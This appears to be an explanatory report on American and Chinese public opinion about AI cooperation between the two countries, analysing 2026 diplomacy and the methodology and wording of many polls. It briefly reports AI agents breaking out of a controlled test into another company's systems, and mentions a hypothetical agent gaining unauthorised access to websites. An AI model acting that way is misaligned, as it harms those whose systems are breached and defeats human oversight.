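# American and Chinese public opinion on cooperating with each other on AI

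## What the polls ask about and how to read them

Since 2018 pollsters have asked Americans whether the United States should stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI), whether it should sell China the chips that AI systems run on and, less often, whether the two governments should agree on safety rules. Fewer surveys cover the Chinese public, and they are more constrained.

The answers matter because the United States and China lead the world in AI, so a limit that only one of them accepted would do little. Each government would also have to be able to adopt a deal and keep it in force despite opposition at home. In the United States, Congress can block an agreement and the next president can abandon it. Chinese leaders face no competitive national election, so public opinion can affect their decisions only in less direct ways.

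### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The two governments' AI talks grew out of President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. China then confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with Washington on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It took place during a round of trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

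Pollsters asking about US-China cooperation on AI have to choose between "AI" and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. "Super intelligence" may well sound more dangerous to respondents. On 26 September, after the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and went on writing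 "artificial intelligence" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

Trump has resisted restraints on AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

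Trump met Xi on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, summarised in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

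UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that Washington wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported his remarks days before the year's fourth Trump–Xi meeting, due at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments are talking, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI it builds. A poll's date matters because someone who answered a question about cooperation in June 2026 did not know about the incident channel.

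### Six steps of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" can mean at least six things, and they differ in how much each side would have to reveal or give up.

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation, because officials only describe the risks they see and what they do about them, and the result binds nobody. Even that may be close to the limit for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

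An incident channel goes further, because each government has to tell its rival about accidents. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. His example of a trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, also raised these practical matters in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, asking which incidents count, how fast the notice must come, what it must contain, and what happens to a side that stays silent.

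Under common safety standards, both countries would apply the same tests or rules to their own systems. Bessent's plan for the dialogue is to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which falls short of common standards. According to the Chinese commentary, the two sides should start with a shared definition of a "major risk", because later coordination would have no basis without one.

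Reciprocal verified limits are harder still. Each country would agree not to do something, such as train a model above a certain size, and would let the other check. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI shows how far the two countries are from such limits. It is a common rule of a sort, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two have also yet to settle which operations count as "major". A deal on common standards or verified limits is a joint safety agreement, in which the two countries accept common rules while each keeps its own technology.

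Selling chips is a different kind of step because the United States would hand over part of its advantage. Washington already lets Chinese buyers get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, although Bessent says few orders have come in. The six steps therefore do not follow the order in which governments take them, since chip sales already exist and verified limits do not.

In joint development, the last step, the two countries would build advanced AI together and share research, models or chips to do it. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the governments even to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

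Support for one of these steps is a poor guide to support for another. A voter may want a hotline because she distrusts China. Another may accept chip sales as ordinary trade but strongly oppose letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that argues for tighter AI regulation, majorities backed both shared safety standards with other countries and export controls aimed at China. A headline that "Americans want cooperation with China on AI" is nearly useless unless the reader knows which step the pollster described and whether the question named China or only "other countries".

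### Who answers

A survey uses about a thousand people to represent a whole country, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster found them.

For a probability panel, the pollster recruits people by drawing addresses or phone numbers at random. Every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can calculate how far the sample might differ from the population by chance alone. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom signed up on a website in return for small payments. Such panels are cheap and quick, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in one, and people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from others in ways that affect their answers about technology.

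Pollsters correct some of this with weights. If women are 52 percent of voters but only 40 percent of respondents, the pollster counts each woman's answers 1.3 times and each man's 0.8 times. This works only for the traits the pollster weights for, and only if the women who answered think like the women who did not.

### The margin of error, worked through

For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error on a percentage is

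1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer (as a fraction) and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, so pollsters usually quote that value for the whole survey.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), for example, gives results for 1,007 likely voters reached through web panels on 10 and 11 June. The formula for margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about ±3.1 points, but the institute reports ±4.2.

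Solving the formula for n with the larger margin, 4.2 points, gives n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.042)², or about 544. The 1,007 answers therefore carry roughly as much information as 544 answers from a simple random sample would. Statisticians call the ratio between the two numbers, about 1.85, the design effect.

Weighting is the likely cause, though the institute does not explain how it arrived at 4.2. It weighted responses by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. Unequal weights reduce precision because the result depends more on the people with the largest weights. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. This equals the actual sample size, n, when all the weights are equal, and shrinks as they become more unequal.

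The effect of these weights is partly visible in the published results. A question for people who had voted in 2024 went to 823 respondents, 82 percent of the sample, but voters make up 95 percent of the weighted sample. If 823 is a raw count, as it seems to be, then each of the other 184 people counts for about a quarter of an average respondent. That adjustment alone would raise the variance by only about 12 percent. The reported margin of error implies an increase of 85 percent, so the rest of the weighting must account for most of it.

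The margin of error is also larger for subgroups. The sample included about 350 Democrats and about as many Republicans. With the same design effect, the margin for either party is around ±7 points, and a gap between the parties has to reach about ten points before it is hard to attribute to chance. All these figures assume that the weighted sample of volunteers behaves like a random sample, which no formula can guarantee.

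### What no margin covers

The margin of error is calculated from the share of respondents giving an answer (p) and the sample size (n), so it doesn't account for how the question is worded. It describes how much results would vary if a pollster asked many random samples the same question. A slanted question biases the results from every sample in the same direction. Surveying 100,000 people would reduce the margin to ±0.3 points but would not reduce that bias.

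The alternatives a poll offers can matter just as much. In the June poll, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose the same ban over mandatory safety guardrails. The same people answered both questions, and the 42-point difference is ten times the reported margin of error.

Most of the polls on AI and China use one of three forms of question. In an agree/disagree question, respondents say whether they agree with a single statement, such as the institute's "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Agreement tends to be high because some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, and a statement like this one mentions no tradeoff. On an importance scale, people rate one goal, such as staying ahead of China, from "very important" to "not at all important". A respondent can rate both that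 goal and preventing accidents as very important, so the pollster doesn't learn which one the respondent would give up.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between set options. The institute, for example, had them choose between letting companies volunteer their models for government testing and requiring companies to submit them. A forced choice between goals that may conflict, such as safety rules and a lead over China, is a trade-off question. It comes closer to the decisions governments face, but the pollster writes both options, and a respondent who thinks the country can have both can only answer "not sure".

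Many pollsters also give a short argument for each side before they ask for support or opposition, and these arguments can frame the issue. In the institute's question on international standards, supporters argued that AI risks do not stop at national borders, a shared-risk frame that presents advanced AI as a danger to everyone. Opponents warned that China would carry on "developing AI without restrictions", a racing frame that presents AI as a contest that one side wins. Few people have a settled view on inspection regimes for AI before a pollster brings them up, but many will pick an answer anyway. Survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a non-attitude, and such answers probably change most easily with the wording.

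A split-sample experiment is the cleanest way to measure how much wording changes answers. The pollster gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compares their answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. This holds even in an opt-in panel, at least for the people in it, though the effect may be larger or smaller in the wider public. These experiments need many respondents. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6.2 points before accounting for any precision lost to weighting, so a survey of ordinary size can easily miss a real wording effect of four or five points.

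## American views of China and of selling it technology

Most Americans have a settled view of China, though few have one of AI inspections, and their views of China have softened since about 2023. Majorities now oppose deep cuts in trade with China and want their government to cooperate with it. About two-thirds would still stop American companies from selling it sensitive technology.

### Warmer feelings, from a low base

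In September 2026 Pew Research Center asked 1,168 adults from its probability panel to rate China from 0 (as cold as possible) to 100 (as warm as possible). The average rating was 37, up from 28 in 2021 (*Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*, 2026). Pew counts any rating below 50 as cold, and by that measure 54 percent of Americans are cold towards China, down from 68 percent. Only 19 percent are warm.

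The share of Americans who told Pew they viewed China favourably rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in March 2026, and the share calling it an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 28 percent, The Business Times' *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026) reported. Gallup recorded a 19-point rise in favourability between 2023 and 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for a less hawkish China policy. Pew Research Center's *How Americans feel about G20 countries* (2026) shows that China is still among the G20 members Americans feel coldest towards, along with Saudi Arabia and Russia. The share of Americans confident that Xi will do the right thing in world affairs has doubled since 2023, but only to 17 percent, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026).

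The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled Americans on foreign policy for about fifty years, asks whether the United States should pursue "friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or actively limit the growth of its power. In 2024, 40 percent chose cooperation. The share rose to 53 percent in July 2025 (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025) and 57 percent in July 2026, when 40 percent favored limiting China's power (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026). The 2026 poll surveyed 2,156 adults (Exame, *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa*, 2026). Support for cooperation is still below its 2019 peak of 68 percent.

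Respondents to that question had to choose between friendly cooperation and limits on China, though a government can pursue both. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 60 percent of Americans favoured a mixed policy of cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary, and 61 percent of Chinese respondents favoured the same policy towards the United States. Some of the 57 percent who chose friendly cooperation would therefore probably also accept limits on China, and some of the 40 percent who chose limits would probably accept cooperation.

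### Party, age and the reasons for the shift

Democrats give China an average of 43 on Pew's scale, and Republicans give it 29. The gap between the parties on policy has also widened. The share of Democrats who favoured cooperation rose from 47 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025, when 33 percent of Republicans favoured it. That was the widest gap since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

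Republican support for cooperation has since risen too, reaching 43 percent in 2026, the South Korean journalist 최 (2026) reported in *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요*. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63 percent want to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans prefer cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61 percent of the Republicans in the survey.

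Age matters as well. For the past decade Pew has found adults under 50 about ten points warmer towards China than older people, but younger Americans have not always been more likely to favour engagement with it. In 2024, 38 percent of Generation Z (the youngest adults) favoured engagement, the same share as among baby boomers. By 2025 the figures were 59 percent for Generation Z and 48 percent for baby boomers, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*. Even so, adults under 50 are still about twice as likely to rate China coldly as warmly.

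In 2025, the Chicago Council offered several explanations for the shift in American opinion. Democrats may have been comfortable with competition under a Democratic president but not with Trump's version of it. Democrats and independents were also more worried about problems at home, and tariffs had made people think about prices. None of these explanations requires Americans to trust Beijing more. According to 최, the Council still could not tell in 2026 whether Americans had changed their minds about China or were reacting against Trump's policies. If the shift is mostly a reaction against his policies, a new president could reverse part of it.

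Trump pursued engagement with Xi in 2026, but his most committed supporters' views changed little. The share of MAGA Republicans who wanted to limit China's power fell from 69 percent in 2025 to 63 percent in 2026. The idea that voters simply copy their party's leader therefore doesn't fit well either.

### What Americans would trade

American views have changed most on trade. In 2021, 57 percent of Americans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs they favoured significantly reducing trade with China, even if that raised costs for consumers. In 2026 only 34 percent did, according to the Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). That year, 59 percent of Republicans still favoured reducing trade, compared with 28 percent of independents and 21 percent of Democrats.

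These figures come from the Council's poll with the broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos, which NPR published in May as Trump left for Beijing. Ipsos asked 1,025 adults most of the questions about China on 13–15 March, two months before the summit. It used a probability panel, and the margin of error was ±3.1 points.

The trade question mentions higher prices, which probably explains some of the fall. Someone can oppose higher prices without thinking any better of China. In the same poll, 58 percent called China a rival or an adversary, and 78 percent believed it wanted to dominate the world. Seventy-two percent, including 70 percent of Republicans, supported a deal that lowered tariffs in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods. That question described a gain for each country and no concession that would worry voters about security.

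Committee of 100, a non-profit organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, also found majority support for cooperation. It surveyed over 2,000 adults in June 2025 with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Groundbreaking Research Shows Americans Favor Cooperation with China, Despite Washington’s Tough Approach* (2026) reports that 59 percent wanted more cooperation. The question was about the American government working more closely with China's, according to Zhou (2026) in the state-run China Daily. It did not ask about AI.

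Only 23 percent of Americans supported a broad ban on students and researchers from China coming to the United States to do research, according to Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington’s tough approach* (2026). Support was 16 percent among Democrats and 34 percent among Republicans. The organisation, whose mission includes "constructive U.S.-China relations", chose this finding to show how far American goodwill extends.

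A month after that survey, 41 percent told the Chicago Council that they would limit the number of Chinese students, 18 points more than had supported a ban. The difference is unsurprising, since a limit can be a modest cap while a ban excludes everyone. A sponsor can make Americans look open by asking about a ban, or wary by asking about a limit.

### What they would not sell

In the Council's March 2026 poll, 69 percent of Americans supported prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 87 percent of Republicans, 65 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats. This is the most useful figure on technology because it comes from a probability sample and can be compared with earlier results.

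Some of the gap between 34 percent support for cutting trade and 69 percent for a technology ban may come from the wording. The technology question calls the products "sensitive," which makes selling them sound risky, and unlike the trade question, it mentions no cost. Party also affects the answers. Democratic support for the ban fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in Trump's first year back. It has since recovered by only five points, which could be chance in a subgroup of a few hundred people.

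American Compass's AI & China Survey (2026) included questions specifically about AI chips. YouGov interviewed 1,039 people on 1–5 May and matched them down to a sample of 1,000 to resemble registered voters. American Compass, a conservative think tank, has called for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Respondents to its chip question first read that the United States was "far ahead" in AI chips, then read a case for selling them to China and a case for prohibiting sales. The case for selling was that American companies would lead the Chinese market, which would give the United States a strategic advantage. The case for prohibition was that America should keep the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. This last point directly rebuts the case for selling, which includes no reply to the argument about the lead.

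Everyone then considered a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best. People who had chosen sales could retreat to older chips, and people who had chosen prohibition could soften to the same position. No one could move from sales to a ban. The final result was:

- 58 percent would sell China no AI chips at all.
- 33 percent would sell only the less advanced ones.
- 9 percent would sell the most advanced.

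The 58 percent chose a ban twice, the second time when offered a compromise. That makes the figure more reliable than one from a single question, although the opening arguments favour prohibition and respondents had no "not sure" option. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans, 55 percent of independents and half of Democrats supported a total ban. Only 39 percent of Generation Z did, but that group had 122 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about ±9 points before weighting. Every group opposed selling the best chips.

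This refusal doesn't depend on seeing AI as a race. Half of the same respondents said winning the AI race was very or somewhat important (the sponsor's summary gives 54 percent, but its chart adds up to 50), and a quarter said AI is not a race and everyone benefits from progress. When American Compass asked supporters of restrictions for their best reason, they most often picked the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, ahead of the race for leadership.

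In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026), 64 percent prioritized restricting chip sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security", while 25 percent prioritized helping American companies sell more. The phrase "when needed" makes the first option easy to choose, since even a supporter of chip sales can accept some restrictions.

AIPI also described three bills before Congress and found majorities for each:

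- 60 percent supported, and 15 percent opposed, the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters check for and report diversion of chips to banned countries or users.
- 63 percent supported, and 14 percent opposed, the MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China.
- 66 percent supported, and 13 percent opposed, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports.

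AIPI gave respondents no arguments against the bills, and between a fifth and a quarter were unsure about each one. Answers to a one-sentence summary of an unfamiliar bill show which way people lean, but an industry campaign against the bill could well change those answers.

### Why people want a deal and a chip ban

American Compass also asked what Trump should seek at the Beijing summit. By 66 to 12 percent, respondents preferred a deal that would increase economic cooperation to a hard line that would "further separate our two economies". The think tank favors separation, so it had no motive to tilt the question toward a deal. The wording probably did so anyway, since "deal" sounds constructive and the question left out what America would give up for one.

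Even China hawks preferred the deal, by 55 to 24 percent. American Compass put 39 percent of its sample in this group, which it defined as people who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. The group had about 390 respondents, so the margin of error is roughly ±5 points before weighting, much smaller than the 31-point gap.

Another question in the survey helps explain how the two preferences fit together. Seventy percent agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both the country's private companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. Only 30 percent thought Americans could do business with the companies while avoiding the military. People who hold the majority view can support selling China soybeans, which add little to its military strength, and still see any advanced chip as a possible weapon.

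In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans rated avoiding a military conflict as a very important goal for relations with China, and 58 percent said the same of keeping America's technological edge. Republicans put the technological edge first and Democrats put avoiding conflict first, but majorities in both parties wanted both. An agreement that lowers the risk of conflict without sharing American technology would serve both goals.

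This has different consequences for each step of cooperation:

- **Talks and an incident channel** transfer no technology. None of these surveys asked about them, but they ask less of voters than the trade deals that large majorities support.
- **Common safety standards** also leave each country with its own systems. Voters might object if officials had to share testing methods that reveal how American models work.
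- **Reciprocal verified limits** are harder to predict. They would reduce a danger that many people fear, but they might also cost the United States some of its lead, and 70 percent of Americans doubt that Chinese companies are independent of the state that would be promising compliance.
- **Chip sales** are what Americans most clearly oppose, at least for the best chips. If the American Compass figures are right, 42 percent would accept sales of older ones.
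- **Joint development** would involve sharing chips or models, so opposition to chip sales probably carries over. Sharing research is less clear-cut, since few Americans want to ban Chinese scientists.

The Trump administration has gone ahead with licensed chip sales anyway. This may do it little political harm, because most Americans don't follow relations with China. Montanaro (2026) reported for NPR in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* that only 42 percent follow them even somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent who follow the economy.

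## How Americans weigh AI leadership against AI safety

Pollsters have tried to measure how much Americans would give up to stay ahead of China in AI, which can't be inferred from support for a ban on chip sales. Some ask how important it is for the United States to lead, and most people say it is at least somewhat important. Others make people choose between safety and either leadership or speed, and most choose safety, by four to one or more in several polls. It is less clear whether these people would support a joint safety agreement, because none of the questions described one.

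### How much Americans want to lead

Published figures for the share of Americans who think AI leadership is important range from 43 to 79 percent. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults from its probability panel, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American technological competitiveness, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). RAND, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, and 72 percent rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 (RAND, *Majority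 of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

Most of the gap between the Pew and Gallup figures comes from which answers each pollster counts as a yes. Pew offered five answers, and its headline figure counts only the top two. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the full results as 22 percent "extremely important", 21 percent "very", 34 percent "somewhat", 13 percent "not too" and 9 percent "not at all". Adding "somewhat important" brings the total to 77 percent, two points below Gallup's figure.

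RAND's results can be broken down in the same way. Thirty-seven percent of its respondents chose 10, which RAND had defined as "critical to U.S. national interest". Adding those who chose 9 gives 44 percent, almost exactly Pew's headline figure. Adding 8 gives 56 percent, and adding 7 and 6 gives 72 percent. RAND took its results as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a must-win contest. That is a fair description of the people who chose 10, but it fits the 27 percent who chose 6, 7 or 8 less well, since 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale.

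Small differences in wording probably matter too. Gallup asked about the country having more advanced AI than others, while Pew asked about it being *the* leader, which is a little more demanding. Half of American Compass's respondents called winning the AI race important, far below Pew's 77 percent, but they could also answer that AI isn't a race, an option Pew didn't offer.

The order of the questions may have pushed Pew's figure up by getting respondents to think about China first. According to its published questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, and immediately afterward asked how important American leadership was. Pew reversed the list of answers for some respondents so that neither end of the scale gained from coming first, but it asked everyone the two questions in the same order.

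Competing with China ranked last among six goals for the government's approach to AI in a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* in the Los Angeles Times. Smaller majorities gave those ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

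That last figure is close to Pew's 43 percent and uses the same two top categories. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with a similar ranking, but the poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for limits on AI.

Few Americans are hostile to the United States leading in AI, but older people, men and Republicans care more about it. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of those aged 65 and over thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. So did 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and 50 percent of men and 36 percent of women. Still, 69 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat important.

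RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were close to those on American leadership, with 38 percent choosing 10 and 72 percent choosing 6 or more. After controlling for age, sex and education, RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concluded that the worry comes from how people see China in general. If that is right, relations between the two governments could change how people feel about a Chinese lead even if nothing changes in AI.

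### Who Americans think is ahead

Many Americans who want their country to lead in AI think it isn't leading. Pew found that 36 percent believed China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent believed the United States was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Democrats put China ahead by 43 to 9 percent, and Republicans by 30 to 17 percent.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 22 percent of Americans thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, 12 percent thought it was moving ahead, 34 percent thought it was keeping pace and 32 percent were unsure. Only 15 percent were confident that the country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, nearly half thought the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in space.

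These beliefs make it harder to interpret answers to any poll question that warns of losing the lead. A pollster who asks whether people would accept stricter rules "even if" the lead goes to China assumes the US is ahead, which one in eight Americans believes, according to Pew. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may be more willing to accept the rules because there seems little left to lose, or less willing because they take the question to mean falling further behind. The published percentages don't show how many people read the question each way.

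Beliefs about which country leads in AI would also affect how people see an agreement. Someone who believes China leads would see a limit on both countries as holding back the front-runner, while someone who believes the United States leads may see the same limit as a concession. Because a third of the public is unsure who leads, a poll introduction that names a leader could settle that question for many respondents.

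### Safety against speed

Several pollsters, including Gallup in its 2025 survey and Quinnipiac University, have asked people to choose between safety and speed, or to accept a stated downside. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier of its two polls on the subject, describes its method as dialing random phone numbers and using live interviewers. The newer poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September.

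In December 2025, Fox News (2025) polled 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly directed the poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a second Fox News poll with the same design, from May 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults conducted over the four days ending 20 September 2026.

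| Poll | Safety option | Rival option or stated cost | Chose safety | Chose the rival or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Make AI companies meet independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
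| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully, to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

Safety wins easily on every question in the table, but the share choosing the alternative ranges from 9 to 23 percent. It is smallest where choosing safety would only take more time and largest where it seems to mean giving up first place. Some of that difference comes from how many respondents picked a side. Eleven percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while almost all of Fox's chose an answer. If Gallup's undecided respondents had split evenly, its result would have been about 85 to 15, not far from Fox's 80 to 20 when the question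 named China. The samples, dates and methods also differ, so the table can only suggest that support for safety depends on what people think they would be giving up.

Most of these questions make safety the easier choice. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, or reduce them. Reuters and Ipsos used the phrase "safely and responsibly", which few people would oppose. None of the five polls explained how much slower development would be, what jobs or medical advances might be lost, or how far ahead another country might get. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. Ninety-seven percent of its respondents thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent thought the government should write them for private companies, about as many as wanted companies to agree on a shared set. The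 80 percent who chose to maintain rules may therefore include both people who want a voluntary industry code and people who want federal licensing.

The two Fox News polls show how much answers depend on the alternative offered. Fox News reported that in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development over staying ahead of countries like China. Five months later, when the alternative was promoting innovation, older voters were more likely to choose safety, with 88 percent of those 65 and over putting protecting the public first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. This fits Pew's finding that older Americans care much more than younger ones about leading in AI. Older Americans may be more willing than the young to give up new products, but less willing to give up a lead over China. This is only a likely explanation, because the age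 groups in each Fox poll are small and the two questions also differ in what "safety" means.

The preference for safety predates the alarming news of summer 2026. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans, and 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be "the first country to get extremely powerful AI", according to TIME. In that question, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could choose it solely out of fear of China.

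Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, thought the 2024 results showed that voters saw stopping AI as impossible and letting industry do as it likes as risky, and wanted something in between. In June 2026, the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* again found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute has a stake in that result, but polls by Gallup, whose partner works on competitiveness, and Fox News, which has a conservative audience, found much the same.

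News has moved opinion less than one might expect. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and into another company's systems, and in September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March and 44 percent in April 2025. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose slightly, from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September.

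### When the price is a Chinese lead

Politicians who oppose AI rules usually argue that the rules would let China win. Change Research, a polling company, tested that argument in April 2026 by asking 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A majority did, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were more sceptical than other voters, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. In the company's March 2025 survey, majorities in every party supported stricter rules when the trade-off was American companies becoming less competitive globally.

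In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). But they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

The split in Politico's poll is far from the 73 to 23 percent that Reuters and Ipsos found in the same month. One difference is that Reuters/Ipsos asked people to rank two good things, safety and being ahead, so they could choose safety without picturing a loss. Politico asked whether falling behind was acceptable. People often dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and the word "behind" frames the choice as a loss.

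The most hawkish result in these surveys came from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. It reported that a plurality of respondents, 43 percent, thought the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The question did not cover what the government should do about either risk. Its wording also referred to the Communist Party, where most pollsters say "China", and the party's name probably reminds people of the Chinese government's worst conduct.

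The same respondents were more cautious about policy. At first, 66 percent preferred limits on rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred to allow it. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of a Chinese lead, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

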